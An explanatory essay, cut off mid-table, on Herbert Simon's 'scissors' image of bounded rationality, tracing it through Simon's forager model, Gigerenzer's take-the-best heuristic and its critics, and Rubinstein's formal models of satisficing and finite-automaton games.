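# Simon's scissors: environment and computation in bounded rationality

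## What the two blades are

Bounded rationality is the rational behavior of an agent whose information, time and computing power are limited. The idea is chiefly the work of Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American social scientist who worked in political science, economics, psychology and computer science and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. In his best-known image for it, from *Invariants of Human Behavior* (1990), Simon described human rational behavior as "shaped by a scissors" whose blades are the structure of the task environment and "the computational capabilities of the actor".

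A task environment consists of the features of a situation that affect whether and how an agent reaches its goal. For someone who has to cross a city by noon, it includes the streets, the bus timetable and the traffic, but not the color of the buses. Computational capabilities are what the agent can perceive, remember and calculate in the time it has. They determine whether the traveler can keep the timetable in mind, for example, or compare forty routes before the next bus leaves. On Simon's view, predicting which route the traveler will take requires a description of both the city and the traveler.

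The two blades are less separate than the metaphor suggests, and a description of either has to mention the other. According to *Lifeworld Analysis* (Agre and Horswill, 1997), Simon and his long-time collaborator, the computer scientist Allen Newell, used "task environment" in a way that means agents with different senses and possible actions have different task environments, even if their surroundings and goals are identical. A printed timetable is part of the task environment of a person who can read it, but not of a dog at the same bus stop. As Agre and Horswill point out, this blurs the line between agent and environment. Simon had accepted a version of this point by 1956, when he wrote that what counts as an organism's environment depends on its needs and senses.

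### The agent Simon wanted to replace

Simon criticized the idealized agent of economics, which has complete preferences and unlimited computation and always picks the best option given its information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces this figure, often called *homo economicus*, from the self-interested individual John Stuart Mill described in 1844, through William Stanley Jevons, who gave it a mathematical form in 1871, to Frank Knight, whose 1921 version also had perfect foresight. An idealized agent may lack information, but it can always work out everything that follows from the information it has.

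In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) proposed replacing economic man with an agent whose rationality is compatible with the information and computing power that organisms actually have, in the kinds of environment they live in. This proposal already contained both blades, the agent's computational capacities and its environment, 35 years before Simon wrote the sentence about the scissors.

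The behavior that Simon expected from such an agent is satisficing: searching through options and taking the first that is good enough. The threshold that an option must reach is the agent's aspiration level. Simon's example was the sale of a house. A seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price takes the first offer that reaches it. That seller doesn't have to rank all possible offers or guess at the offers that might come next month. Each offer needs only a yes or a no. The price of this economy is plain enough, since a better offer may arrive the day after the sale. Nor does the aspiration level have to stay where it is. Simon expected it to rise when acceptable options are easy to find and to fall when they are hard to find, so that the agent learns something about its environment without ever surveying it. (The economist Ariel Rubinstein later wrote the procedure out formally.)

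Simon eventually split the question of whether the satisficing seller is rational into two. A choice is substantively rational if it suits the goal, and procedurally rational if the way of reaching it was sound. He illustrated the difference with the problem of finding the cheapest diet that supplies a given list of nutrients. Once the prices and the nutrients are known, the problem has a definite answer, and a person who eats that diet is acting substantively rationally, even if they found it by luck. The procedural question is how a person could find the diet and how much work the method takes. This question would be pointless for an omniscient being, because no method would take it any effort.

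The distinction explains why economists had managed with one blade, the environment. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) observed that in the theory of the idealized agent, all the predictive power comes from describing the environment. If the agent always finds the best option, anyone who knows the agent's goal, options and information can predict the choice without observing anyone choose. He granted that theories of bounded rationality lack this simplicity, but they make much weaker assumptions about what people can do.

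### The argument from chess

Simon's scissors sentence of 1990 concludes an argument that starts from chess. The rules of chess are short and precise, so in principle one could work backward from every finished position and learn whether White can force a win. But the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10^120 possible games, too many for any player or machine to go through. Simon reasoned that if a game with 64 squares and six kinds of pieces is beyond exact calculation, so is nearly any problem of ordinary life.

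Agents must therefore approximate, and they can do so in many ways. One chess player counts material and another looks for an attack on the king, so they make different moves from the same position with the same goal. An agent's behavior thus depends on its procedures as well as its task. To predict or explain that behavior, a theory must describe both the processes inside the agent and the environment it is adapting to. Simon applied this to computers as much as to people.

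The step from chess to ordinary life is too quick if it covers every decision, since a shopper who picks the cheaper of two identical cans of tomatoes has easily made an exact calculation. Simon allowed for exceptions. How many there are depends on how often the environment makes decisions that easy, which is a question about the first blade. The step from "agents approximate" to "their procedures matter" holds only if different approximations lead to different choices. Where every sensible shortcut leads to the same option, an economist who assumes an idealized agent will predict behavior well, but for the wrong reason. Different shortcuts plainly lead to different choices in chess, but somebody has to check whether they do in other tasks.

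Simon made this argument in a paper about invariants, the regularities that a science can rely on to stay constant. Physics has many of them, but they are harder to find in psychology because an adaptive system changes its behavior when its surroundings change. If the same person gets a different puzzle, or the same puzzle on different terms, behavior that looked like a law can disappear. The philosopher Marcin Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, reads Simon as finding the constant in the agent's inner architecture. That architecture limits how far the agent can adapt, and it stays the same across environments, so it is relevant to explaining behavior in any of them. For example, short-term memory has a small capacity, but this limit affects behavior only when a task strains it, so an observer needs to know the task to detect the limit.

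### An ant, and people who solve puzzles

*The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996), which grew out of lectures from the late 1960s, gives an example in which nearly all the visible complexity comes from the environment. An ant walks home across a beach, and its path is so jagged that it would be hard to find a simple formula for it. Yet the ant has no elaborate plan. It knows roughly where home is, cannot see far, and deals with each obstacle when it gets there. The path turns because the sand is uneven, and the same ant would take a much simpler path across a flat floor.

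Simon supported this with a thought experiment in which an engineer builds a machine with an ant's size, legs and eyesight. The engineer gives it a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around obstacles too high to climb. Its path over the same beach would look much like the ant's. Simon then proposed that humans, too, might be fairly simple as behaving systems, and that much of the complexity of their behavior might reflect the complexity of their environment.

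Both blades are needed to explain behavior. Some advocates of embodied cognition, the view that thinking depends essentially on the body and its surroundings, have read Simon as promising that people will be easy to understand because most of the complexity lies outside them. Miłkowski (2017), in *Situatedness and Embodiment of Computational Systems*, calls this a huge simplification. If two people perform differently on the same task in the same conditions, the environment cannot explain the difference.

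Newell and Simon studied such differences with number puzzles in which each letter stands for a digit. In one, the solver must make DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT a correct sum. Ten letters can take ten digits in 3,628,800 ways, far too many to try, but the puzzle has structure. Suppose the solver is told that D is 5, as in the usual version. The last column is then 5 + 5, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In the second column from the left, O plus E ends in O, which can happen only if E is 0 or 9. T is already 0, so E is 9. In the next-to-last column, L + L plus the carried 1 must be odd, so R is odd. The first column shows that R is greater than 5, and 9 is taken, so R is 7.

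These shortcuts belong to the task, and anyone can use them who notices them and can remember what they have already worked out. People differ in both abilities. Newell and Simon wrote computer simulations of individual solvers, which worked one step at a time with limited short-term memory, and used them to explain and predict how each person solved the problem. Miłkowski lists two of their general conclusions that seem opposed but are compatible. The first is that the task environment and the solver's intelligence largely determine behavior, regardless of the solver's internal details. The second is that solvers still differ substantially in method as well as in speed or capacity. The sum rules out most of what a solver might sensibly do but leaves a good deal open, and the solver's own procedure determines the rest.

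### A forager with short sight

Simon's ant is an illustration, but in 1956 he had already worked out the mathematics for a similar creature. He wanted to know how simple a mechanism of choice could be and still produce behavior as adaptive as that of real organisms. As Miłkowski describes it, the organism needs only food, and it can rest, explore, or go and get food. It sees only a circle of ground around itself, and the ground is bare except for isolated heaps of food. It explores at random until it spots a heap, then goes there and eats. It can spend some of its time resting if finding and fetching an average meal takes less energy than the meal supplies.

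To estimate how likely such an organism is to starve, we can model the ground as a network of points joined by paths. Food is scattered at random over a share *p* of the points, and *d* paths lead onward from each point. The organism sees *v* moves ahead and can go *H* moves without eating.

With every move, *d*^*v* new points come into view at the edge of its sight. The chance that none of them holds food is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *d*^*v* times. Food at the edge of sight is still *v* moves away, so the organism has to see some within its first *H* − *v* moves or it will not arrive in time. The chance that it sees nothing on any of those moves, and starves, is

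(1 − *p*)^((*H* − *v*) × *d*^*v*)

With ten paths from each point and 100 moves between meals, the formula gives these values:

| Share of points with food | Moves the organism can see ahead | Chance of starving before it sees food |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | about 0.00006 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | about 0.38 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | about 0.38 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | about 0.00005 |

A creature with the chance in the first row will probably get through a thousand meals. With a chance of 0.38, it has less than one chance in a hundred of getting through ten. Making food ten times rarer or shortening the creature's vision by one move does about the same damage, and either change can take it from safety to near-certain death. In the last row, a creature that sees only one move ahead does as well as the first one if food is a hundred times more common. We therefore can't say whether one move of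 vision is enough without knowing how much food there is.

The organism's traits are not equally valuable either. If it could see only two moves ahead instead of three, it would need enough reserves to last 972 moves between meals, instead of 100, to make up for the loss. Reserves enter the formula as a multiplier and vision as an exponent, so vision is worth far more than reserves in this world. Reserves are not, strictly speaking, a computational capability, so Simon's second blade covers a little more here than its later name suggests. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a later simulation loosely based on the 1956 model, also shows the importance of fairly direct movement, and of vision where resources are relatively rare.

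The forager has no ranking of outcomes, no map and no estimate of *p*. It satisfices, a word Simon introduced in the 1956 article, by accepting the first heap of food it sees. A second need, such as water, changes little. As long as food and water are scattered independently of each other, the animal can search for both as it wanders, and a simple priority rule keeps it from dying of thirst while it eats.

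The simple rule loses nothing here because Simon scattered the food at random, leaving the organism no clues about where to look. An idealized agent with the same eyes would have almost nothing to calculate and would wander too. Where food grows in clusters, or where water is a sign of food nearby, an organism that can use such clues will do better than one that can't, and Simon allowed for them in the richer version of the model. Miłkowski takes the models to show that very limited agents can choose rationally when their mechanisms of choice reflect the constraints of their environment. He adds that Simon thought the models captured human rationality to some extent. We would need experiments to determine that extent, since the formula cannot settle it.

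### Where the scissors came from

Economists had a scissors metaphor long before Simon's. In his *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall compared arguing over whether usefulness or cost of production determines the value of a good to arguing over whether the upper or lower blade of a pair of scissors cuts paper. Marshall's blades are demand and supply. Simon knew the book, since he opened his Nobel lecture with its first lines, which he read as proclaiming economics a psychological science. He could therefore have borrowed the metaphor, but this doesn't show that he did, and neither of his two sentences about scissors mentions Marshall.

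The first of those sentences is from *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Newell and Simon's book reporting their work on puzzles. The historian of economics Enrico Petracca (2015) quotes it in *A tale of paradigm clash* and finds the idea implicit in Simon's work since at least 1956. Just as scissors need two blades to cut paper, Newell and Simon wrote, "a theory of thinking and problem solving cannot predict behavior" unless it analyzes both the structure of task environments and the limits of rational adaptation to them. In the 1990 version, the two blades shape behavior itself, and the second blade is a set of capabilities rather than limits. This later claim is stronger, because a psychologist could accept the 1972 rule for building theories and still doubt that environment and mind jointly shape every rational act.

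Simon did not always use both blades. His 1955 paper for economists focused on the limits of the organism, while his paper for psychologists a year later focused on the environment. In a 2015 paper, Petracca distinguished two versions of bounded rationality in Simon's work. The wide version is the scissors, in which cognition and environment complement each other. The narrow version is only the hypothesis that people have limited knowledge and computing power, and Simon tended to fall back on it when he dealt with professional economists. The narrow version is the one that caught on in economics. Petracca counts Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists known for studying systematic errors in judgment, among the heirs of the narrow version, and Gerd Gigerenzer's school among the heirs of the wide one.

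Petracca (2024), in *A double-edged metaphor*, argues that Simon's flexible use of the scissors image gave rise to three versions of it: an adaptive version, for which Simon is well known; a cognition-driven version; and an environment-driven version. Taken alone, the ant on the beach suggests the environment-driven version. In a notice from the KLI, the research institute where he was a fellow, Petracca traces the different versions to Simon's habit of thinking of the world as made of nearly independent modules (*New Publication (invited book chapter): A double-edged metaphor*, 2024). Readers could then treat each blade as a module and study it more or less by itself, and two traditions with little in common could both call themselves Simon's.

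Petracca has since extended the argument to the whole concept in a 2026 chapter, *Bounded Rationality: Making Sense of a Concept's Plurality*. According to KLI's *New Publication* (2026), he traces the strikingly different and sometimes opposite meanings scholars have given the term to Simon's own pluralistic definition, and sorts later approaches by the part of that definition they draw on. This hypothesis may attribute too much to Simon. Petracca's 2015 paper cites a history of the term by Matthias Klaes and Esther-Mirjam Sent, which he reads as showing that the core idea was circulating before Simon and never acquired a fully stable meaning. Simon's two blades may have given later scholars convenient points on which to divide, but some of the disagreement existed before he introduced the metaphor.

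## How a simple rule can fit its environment

Simon held that a theory of behavior must describe both the agent and the environment, but he left open how to tell whether the two suit each other. In the 1990s the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the cognitive scientist Peter Todd and their colleagues built a research program on that question. They first describe the agent by specifying a heuristic, a simple procedure that ignores part of the available information, in enough detail for a computer to run it. Then they use mathematics and simulation to work out in which environments the heuristic does well and in which it fails. Finally, they run experiments to find out whether people use the heuristic where it works.

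Ecological rationality is the fit between a decision procedure and the environment in which someone uses it. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes a simple case, catching a ball. A baseball player who sees the ball high in the air can fix their gaze on it, start running, and adjust their speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant. This takes them to where the ball comes down without any calculation of wind or spin. The rule fails if the ball has only just left the bat. The player then has to change the last step and run so that the ball appears to rise at a constant rate. On this view, nobody can tell whether the rule is rational to follow without knowing where the ball is.

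### The quarrel with Kahneman and Tversky

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, by contrast, typically posed a problem that logic, probability theory or statistics can answer, and treated systematic departures from that answer as evidence about how people think. In their best-known problem, participants read a description of Linda that suggests she is a feminist, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% of participants chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

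Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most errors of this kind do not violate probability theory. He condensed his case into two complaints in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996). The first is that the norms are too narrow, since some statisticians refuse to assign a probability to a single event such as Linda's job, and in ordinary English "probable" can simply mean plausible. The second is that Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics are labels rather than procedures. "Representativeness", for example, means judging probability by resemblance, with no account of how people assess resemblance. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that psychologists have used this one word to explain both why gamblers expect black after a run of reds and why basketball fans expect a player who has just scored to score again. The word therefore cannot be used to predict whether people will expect a streak to end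 or continue.

In their reply, *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky objected that Gigerenzer had attacked a caricature of their view. They had always held that heuristics are often useful and sometimes lead to characteristic errors. They studied the errors to learn how people make judgments, as vision researchers study illusions to learn how people see. For example, a mountain looks closer on a clear day than on a hazy one, which shows that people use haze to judge distance. By their count, the objection about single events applied to only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 survey (Gigerenzer counted five out of thirteen). They compared many of the judgments with simple measurements, such as how often something actually happens. They also thought that representativeness didn't need a definition in advance, since an experimenter can measure it. They had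 asked one group to rank occupations or fields of study by how well a person fits the stereotype and another to rank them by probability, and the two rankings were nearly identical.

Both sides agreed that the Linda error becomes much rarer when the question is about frequencies, for instance how many of 100 such women are bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky had reported this in 1983, but they denied that asking about frequencies prevents errors in general. They cited an experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower in which participants diagnosed 250 patients, one at a time, and learned after each diagnosis whether they were right. One disease was three times as common as the other. Yet when participants estimated how often a given symptom meant the rare disease, they answered as if the two diseases were equally common.

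Kahneman and Tversky were right that such errors exist, and Gigerenzer granted that frequency judgments can fail. His argument about the choice of test cases is stronger. In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky asked whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Two-thirds of participants chose the first position for most of these letters, although all five are more common in the third. Most consonants, however, are more common in the first position, so a person who relied on that general pattern would get these five letters wrong but do well on consonants as a whole. Both assessments compare the person's answers with actual letter counts and differ only in the environment from which the letters are drawn.

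### Take-the-best, rule by rule

Gigerenzer and Goldstein offered an exact procedure in 1996. Take-the-best is a heuristic for judging which of two objects scores higher on something unknown, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. It relies on cues, features of an object from which a person can infer something unknown about it. A cue has the value 1 if it points to a high score and 0 if it doesn't. The heuristic has three rules:

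- **Search:** look up the cues one at a time, in order of validity. To find a cue's validity, take all the pairs of objects that differ on it and calculate the share in which the object with the 1 really does score higher.
- **Stopping:** stop at the first cue on which one object has a 1 and the other does not.
- **Decision:** infer that the object with the 1 scores higher.

If no cue separates the objects, the person guesses. The full version has an earlier step, in which a person who recognizes only one of the two objects chooses it, provided that recognized objects tend to have high scores.

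*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) applies the rules to homelessness in American cities. The most valid cue to a high rate is rent control, followed by a low vacancy rate. Neither Chicago nor New Orleans had rent control, so the search moves on to the second cue. Chicago had a low vacancy rate and New Orleans did not, which leads to the correct inference that Chicago had more homelessness (6,618 people per million against 2,671). When New York is compared with Chicago, the search stops at the first cue, because only New York had rent control. The inference that New York had more homelessness is wrong, since its rate was 5,024 per million.

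Once take-the-best has stopped at a cue, no later cue can reverse the choice. Whether this does harm depends on the environment. Suppose an object's true score is a weighted sum of three cues. Object A has cue values (1, 0, 0) and object B has (0, 1, 1). Take-the-best stops at the first cue and chooses A, whatever the weights.

| True weights | Score of A | Score of B | Choice of A |
|---|---|---|---|
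| 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 3 | right |
| 3, 2, 2 | 3 | 4 | wrong |

With the weights 4, 2 and 1, the two later cues together cannot outweigh the first. With 3, 2 and 2, they can. In general, suppose that two objects first differ at cue *k*. The chosen object gains the weight *w*ₖ there, and the most that its rival can gain afterwards is the sum of the remaining weights. Take-the-best is therefore certain to choose correctly if, for every cue,

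*w*ₖ > *w*ₖ₊₁ + *w*ₖ₊₂ + … + *w*ₙ

Such weights are called noncompensatory. When there are few cues relative to the number of objects, take-the-best usually does better than counting each object's 1s. Counting improves as cues are added, because many weak cues together can outweigh a strong cue that points to the wrong object.

### The contest of 1999

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) tested take-the-best on 20 real data sets with between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. The tasks included predicting house prices, professors' salaries and dropout rates at Chicago high schools. The researchers randomly split the objects in each set in half. They used one half to estimate what each procedure needed, such as the order of the cues, and tested the procedure on pairs from the other half.

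Take-the-best had three rivals. Multiple regression is a standard statistical method that estimates the best weight for every cue. Tallying counts the 1s and gives every cue equal weight. Minimalist works like take-the-best, except that it goes through the cues in random order. Averaged over the 20 data sets, the results were as follows (guessing would give 50%):

| Procedure | Cues looked up | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
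|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the data it had learned from best, but its accuracy fell nine percentage points on new data, while that of take-the-best fell four. When Gigerenzer and Brighton's team asked audiences of decision theorists to guess the result, the experienced ones expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression. The team itself had expected take-the-best to do slightly worse.

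Take-the-best's lead over regression is only two or three points. On the same 20 problems, a Bayesian network, which estimates how the cues depend on one another, predicted slightly better than take-the-best. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that the gap was within three points on average, though the network took days of computing time. They also report that only 4 of the 20 environments had noncompensatory weights. The condition on weights therefore can't explain why take-the-best did so well in the other 16.

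### Why ignoring information can help

Statisticians explain results like these by splitting prediction error into parts. Imagine that a procedure learns from many different samples of the same size, all from one environment. Each sample leads to somewhat different predictions. Bias is the gap between the average of these predictions and the truth, and variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their average. If the error is squared, then on average

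total error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is the part that no procedure can predict.

Gigerenzer and Brighton give the example of an imaginary town where the temperature over the year follows a cubic curve. They drew samples of 30 noisy readings and fitted curves of varying flexibility to them. A quadratic is biased because it can't match the cubic, but it predicted new temperatures better than a tenth-degree polynomial, which can match it and has no bias. The polynomial was flexible enough to follow the noise in each sample, so its predictions varied widely from one sample to the next.

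Take-the-best keeps variance low by ignoring how the cues depend on one another. A more thorough version would rank each cue by how well it does on the pairs that earlier cues leave undecided. This fits known data better, but the later rankings are based on fewer pairs and so vary more from sample to sample. When the task was to compare the populations of German cities, the thorough version predicted less well than take-the-best. Even the order that best fit the known cities, out of all 362,880 possible orders of nine cues, predicted new cities less well than the simple ranking.

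People usually defend heuristics by saying that thinking takes effort, so it can be worth giving up some accuracy to do less of it. The argument from variance holds even with unlimited computation, because a faster computer would get the same regression weights from the same 30 observations. In investment, for example, a rule that divides money equally among the available funds was tested against 14 optimizing models on seven problems. Although the models had ten years of stock data and the rule used none, the rule came first, second and fifth out of 15 on three measures of performance, and no model consistently earned better returns.

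But a simple rule doesn't always have low variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton also constructed an environment with noncompensatory, uncorrelated cues, where take-the-best has no bias, and the thorough version predicted better there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the formula's simple sum holds for squared error, as with the temperatures. When each answer is just right or wrong, as in the 1999 contest, variance still matters, but it is multiplied with bias rather than added to it.

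The Encyclopedia also notes that Bayesian statisticians introduce bias on purpose, by making assumptions about what is likely before they see the data. An agent with unlimited computation and good prior assumptions could avoid overfitting a small sample as well as take-the-best does. The results are therefore evidence against flexible procedures that must learn nearly everything from a few observations, but not against calculation in general.

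### Whether people change their rule

A heuristic can suit an environment even if nobody uses it there. In an experiment published in 2006, Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto asked participants to act as bank consultants and judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. Participants could use six cues, such as profitability and the qualifications of employees. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, they received feedback only after the first 24 pairs. Take-the-best gave the correct answer in about 90% of cases for one group, and a weighted sum of all the cues did so for the other.

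At the start, only about 30% of choices agreed with take-the-best. This may be because looking up cues was free, which encourages people to use them all. The share then rose in the group for which take-the-best worked and fell in the other group, although nobody had told participants which strategy to use.

This is good evidence that people adapt to the environment, but weaker evidence that they adopt take-the-best. A weighted sum with noncompensatory weights leads to the same choices, so participants may have kept adding up cues and only changed the weights. Rieskamp and Hoffrage varied the time available and found in 1999 that a version of take-the-best for more than two options described people's choices best when they had 20 seconds, while a rule that adds up cues described them best when they had 50. Kahneman wrote that the evidence for the psychological reality of these heuristics "remains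 thin and contested", in a passage that Collins quotes in *Kahneman’s optimistic view of the mind*.

### Objections to the toolbox

Gigerenzer's school calls a person's stock of heuristics the adaptive toolbox. One objection to take-the-best, a heuristic in this toolbox, is that it looks frugal only because the count of 2.4 cues leaves out the work of ranking the cues. The homelessness study used 25 of its 50 cities for learning. Those 25 cities form 300 pairs, so checking six cues on every pair takes 1,800 comparisons before the heuristic can make its first decision.

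Defenders reply that the order of the cues can come from elsewhere. A red deer stag challenging a rival first hears him roar, then walks alongside him, and fights only if neither contest has settled the matter. The order depends on which cue is available first. A person who knows little about the cues can also wait until two of them point to the same object. Minimalist needs no ranking at all, only the knowledge of which way each cue points, but it scored six points less than take-the-best in the contest. A good ranking therefore improves accuracy, but somebody has to do the work of finding it. The objection doesn't affect the accuracy figures, since the researchers ranked the cues using only the half of the data set aside for learning. But it does limit the claim of frugality to the decision itself, excluding the work of ranking the cues.

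Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) raised a different doubt in *Fast, frugal, and rational*. On the German cities, they compared take-the-best with a small neural network, two methods that judge new cases by their similarity to remembered ones, and a program that builds decision trees. Take-the-best did better than the others when there was little data to learn from and slightly worse when there was a lot. Overall, the scores were so similar that Chater and colleagues saw no strong reason to prefer take-the-best as a model of the mind.

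Henry Brighton answered in 2006 that Chater and colleagues had tested each method on all the pairs of cities, including those it had learned from, which favors methods that overfit. When he tested the methods only on new cases, take-the-best predicted better than every rival at every sample size. Chater and colleagues also questioned whether looking up few cues is an advantage for a brain. If memory retrieves many items at once, going through cues one by one may even be slower than combining them, and people combine many cues rapidly when they listen to speech. Accuracy scores can't resolve this question, which requires experiments on how people search for information.

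The philosopher Patricia Rich and colleagues object to the toolbox as a whole. They argue that fitting a toolbox of heuristics to an environment can be intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too fast for any realistic agent. If so, the toolbox only moves the impossible calculation from the moment of decision to the process that gives the agent its heuristics. Nine cues can already be ordered in 362,880 ways for a single heuristic, and a toolbox needs several heuristics and a way to choose among them.

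Intractability results of this kind usually assume that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. Whether this is true is still an open question. Some results in the field instead assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Those results lost their basis in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

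A defender can answer that such results concern the hardest cases, while evolution and learning need only find a toolbox that works tolerably well in the environments that occur. Rieskamp and Otto's participants improved through feedback without searching every possible strategy, but choosing between strategies for one task is far easier than assembling a whole toolbox. To meet the objection, defenders would have to identify which environments make a suitable toolbox easy to find, and Gigerenzer and Brighton concede that even the selection of a heuristic for a given task is far from fully understood.

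### Searching for new heuristics

Researchers now use the scissors to look for new heuristics as well as to test old ones. In *Simon's scissors*, Marewski, Katsikopoulos and Guercini (2024) propose 13 "meta-heuristics", or heuristics for discovering heuristics. They draw on managers, proverbs and ancient texts as well as science, and they count simple verbal advice such as "First listen, then speak" as a heuristic. But they insist that each heuristic come with a hypothesis about the environment it fits.

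This broader definition includes rules such as "First listen, then speak", which nobody can simulate until someone specifies how long to listen and to whom. Gigerenzer's old complaint about vague labels therefore now applies to some of his own school's heuristics. Marewski and colleagues accept that some rules may never become algorithms, but they give examples of rules that have. For instance, Jeff Bezos asked whether he would admire a job candidate, and Gigerenzer and his co-authors expanded that question into a small decision tree.

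*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* presents an automated method for finding the strategies that make the best use of limited computing power across a wide range of environments. The method rediscovered both take-the-best and the weighted sum of all cues.

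## Rubinstein's models and Simon's objections

Gigerenzer's school specified heuristics in exact terms in order to test them on data. The Israeli economist Ariel Rubinstein also wanted exact procedures, but mainly to prove things about them. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), he noted that economic models usually leave out how people and firms reach their decisions, and he set out to write the procedure of choice into the model. He presented the book as a set of tools and admitted that they had achieved little. He found it difficult to name any economic work that dropped the assumption of full rationality and produced results as rich as those of the standard models.

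Rubinstein never mentions the scissors, so any link between his book and the metaphor is an interpretation. If the metaphor is applied, he works mostly on the second blade, the agent's computational abilities. He varies what an agent can remember, distinguish or compute, and takes the environment as a given set of options or a game with fixed rules. But several of his results depend on the environment more than this suggests.

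### When a satisficer looks like a maximizer

Economists have a standard defense of the idealized agent. They want to know what people choose, not how, and people may choose *as if* they were picking the best option from a ranking. Rubinstein shows exactly when this defense works. Suppose we know what an agent would choose from every possible set of options, and write *C*(*A*) for its choice from the set *A*. Its choices meet the consistency condition if, for every set *A*₁ contained in a larger set *A*₂,

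if *C*(*A*₂) is in *A*₁, then *C*(*A*₁) = *C*(*A*₂)

A diner who picks the fish from the full menu, for example, must still pick the fish when the kitchen runs out of soup.

An agent that meets this condition behaves as if it had a ranking of all the options and always took the highest one available. The ranking puts *a* above *b* if the agent takes *a* from the pair {*a*, *b*}. This ranking can't go in a circle. Suppose the agent takes *a* over *b*, and *b* over *c*. It can't take *b* when all three are available, because it would have to take *b* from {*a*, *b*}. It can't take *c* either, because it would have to take *c* from {*b*, *c*}. So it takes *a*, and by the condition it also takes *a* from {*a*, *c*}.

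Rubinstein's formal version of satisficing, which he labels P-2, uses a fixed order of all possible options and a set *S* of satisfactory ones. The agent examines the available options in that order and takes the first that belongs to *S*. If none does, it can take the last one. The set *S* may come from a score *V* and an aspiration level *v*\*, so that an option *a* is satisfactory if *V*(*a*) ≥ *v*\*.

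This procedure meets the consistency condition. If *x* is the first satisfactory option in a large set, it is also the first satisfactory option in any smaller set that contains it, because removing other options can't put a new one ahead of it. If no option is satisfactory, the last option in the large set is also the last in any smaller set that contains it.

An observer could therefore mistake a satisficer for a maximizer. For example, an employer might go through job candidates alphabetically and hire the first with a test score of at least 60. Adams scored 70, Baker 95 and Clark 40. The employer hires Adams whenever Adams applies, and Baker over Clark. An observer would conclude that the employer prefers Adams to Baker and Baker to Clark, and would predict every choice among them correctly, even though the employer chooses Adams over Baker only because Adams comes first alphabetically.

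Rubinstein then changes only the search order. In the procedure he labels P-3, the agent searches small sets in one order and large sets in another. Let *a* and *b* be satisfactory and *c* and *d* not. The agent searches {*a*, *b*} in the order *a*, *b* and takes *a*. It searches {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} in the order *d*, *c*, *b*, *a*, so it rejects *d* and *c* and takes *b*. Since *b* was also available in the smaller set, the condition requires the agent to take *b* there too. No ranking fits both choices, although the agent's standards were the same each time.

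The environment can have the same effect on an agent that has no such rule. Simon's house seller hears offers in the order buyers make them. If two acceptable offers arrive in the opposite order, the seller accepts a different one. The "as if" defense of satisficing therefore has to assume that the environment, the first blade, always presents options in the same order.

It also requires the aspiration level to stay fixed. Rubinstein takes the level as given, much as economists take tastes, whereas Simon expected it to rise when good options are easy to find. An agent that accepts a score of 60 when it has two options, but holds out for 80 when it has ten, can violate the condition even if it searches in a fixed order. P-2 therefore simplifies Simon's satisficing, and the simplification helps it pass the test.

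Rubinstein concluded that P-2 supports the traditional position, but he found it hard to think of other plausible procedures that meet the condition. He also cited experiments in which people violate it. In one, by Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), participants chose between holidays at the same price. Package A offered seven days in Paris and four in London, and package B offered four in Paris and seven in London. Some participants could also choose six days in Paris and three in London, which is worse than A on both counts, and they tended to choose A. Others could also choose three days in Paris and six in London, which is worse than B on both counts, and they tended to choose B. An option that nobody wants should make no difference to a maximizer. Rubinstein's explanation is that people look for a reason to choose an option, and they find one when it is clearly better than another.

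### Machines that can't count to the end

The second half of the book is about games, in which an agent's environment includes other agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. Rubinstein uses these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **I cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **I defect** | 4 | 1 |

Defecting scores more points in any single round, whatever the other player does. If the two play ten rounds and know it, both will defect in the tenth, since neither can be punished afterward. Cooperating in the ninth round then won't be rewarded in the tenth, so they defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both therefore always defect. Each idealized agent ends up with 10 points instead of the 30 it would get if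 both always cooperated.

Rubinstein limits the players by having each choose a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states, to play for them. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. The number of states measures how complex the strategy is. "Cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever" takes two states. "Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect" takes ten, because the machine needs a separate state for each of the nine rounds and one more for defecting.

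He proves his result for a simpler game, in which either player can end the game in any round by stopping. Both players get 3 points for each round in which both continue. A player who stops alone gets 5 and the other gets 0, and if both stop at once they get 1 each. Against a partner who never stops, a ten-round game pays as follows:

| Plan | States needed | Total payoff |
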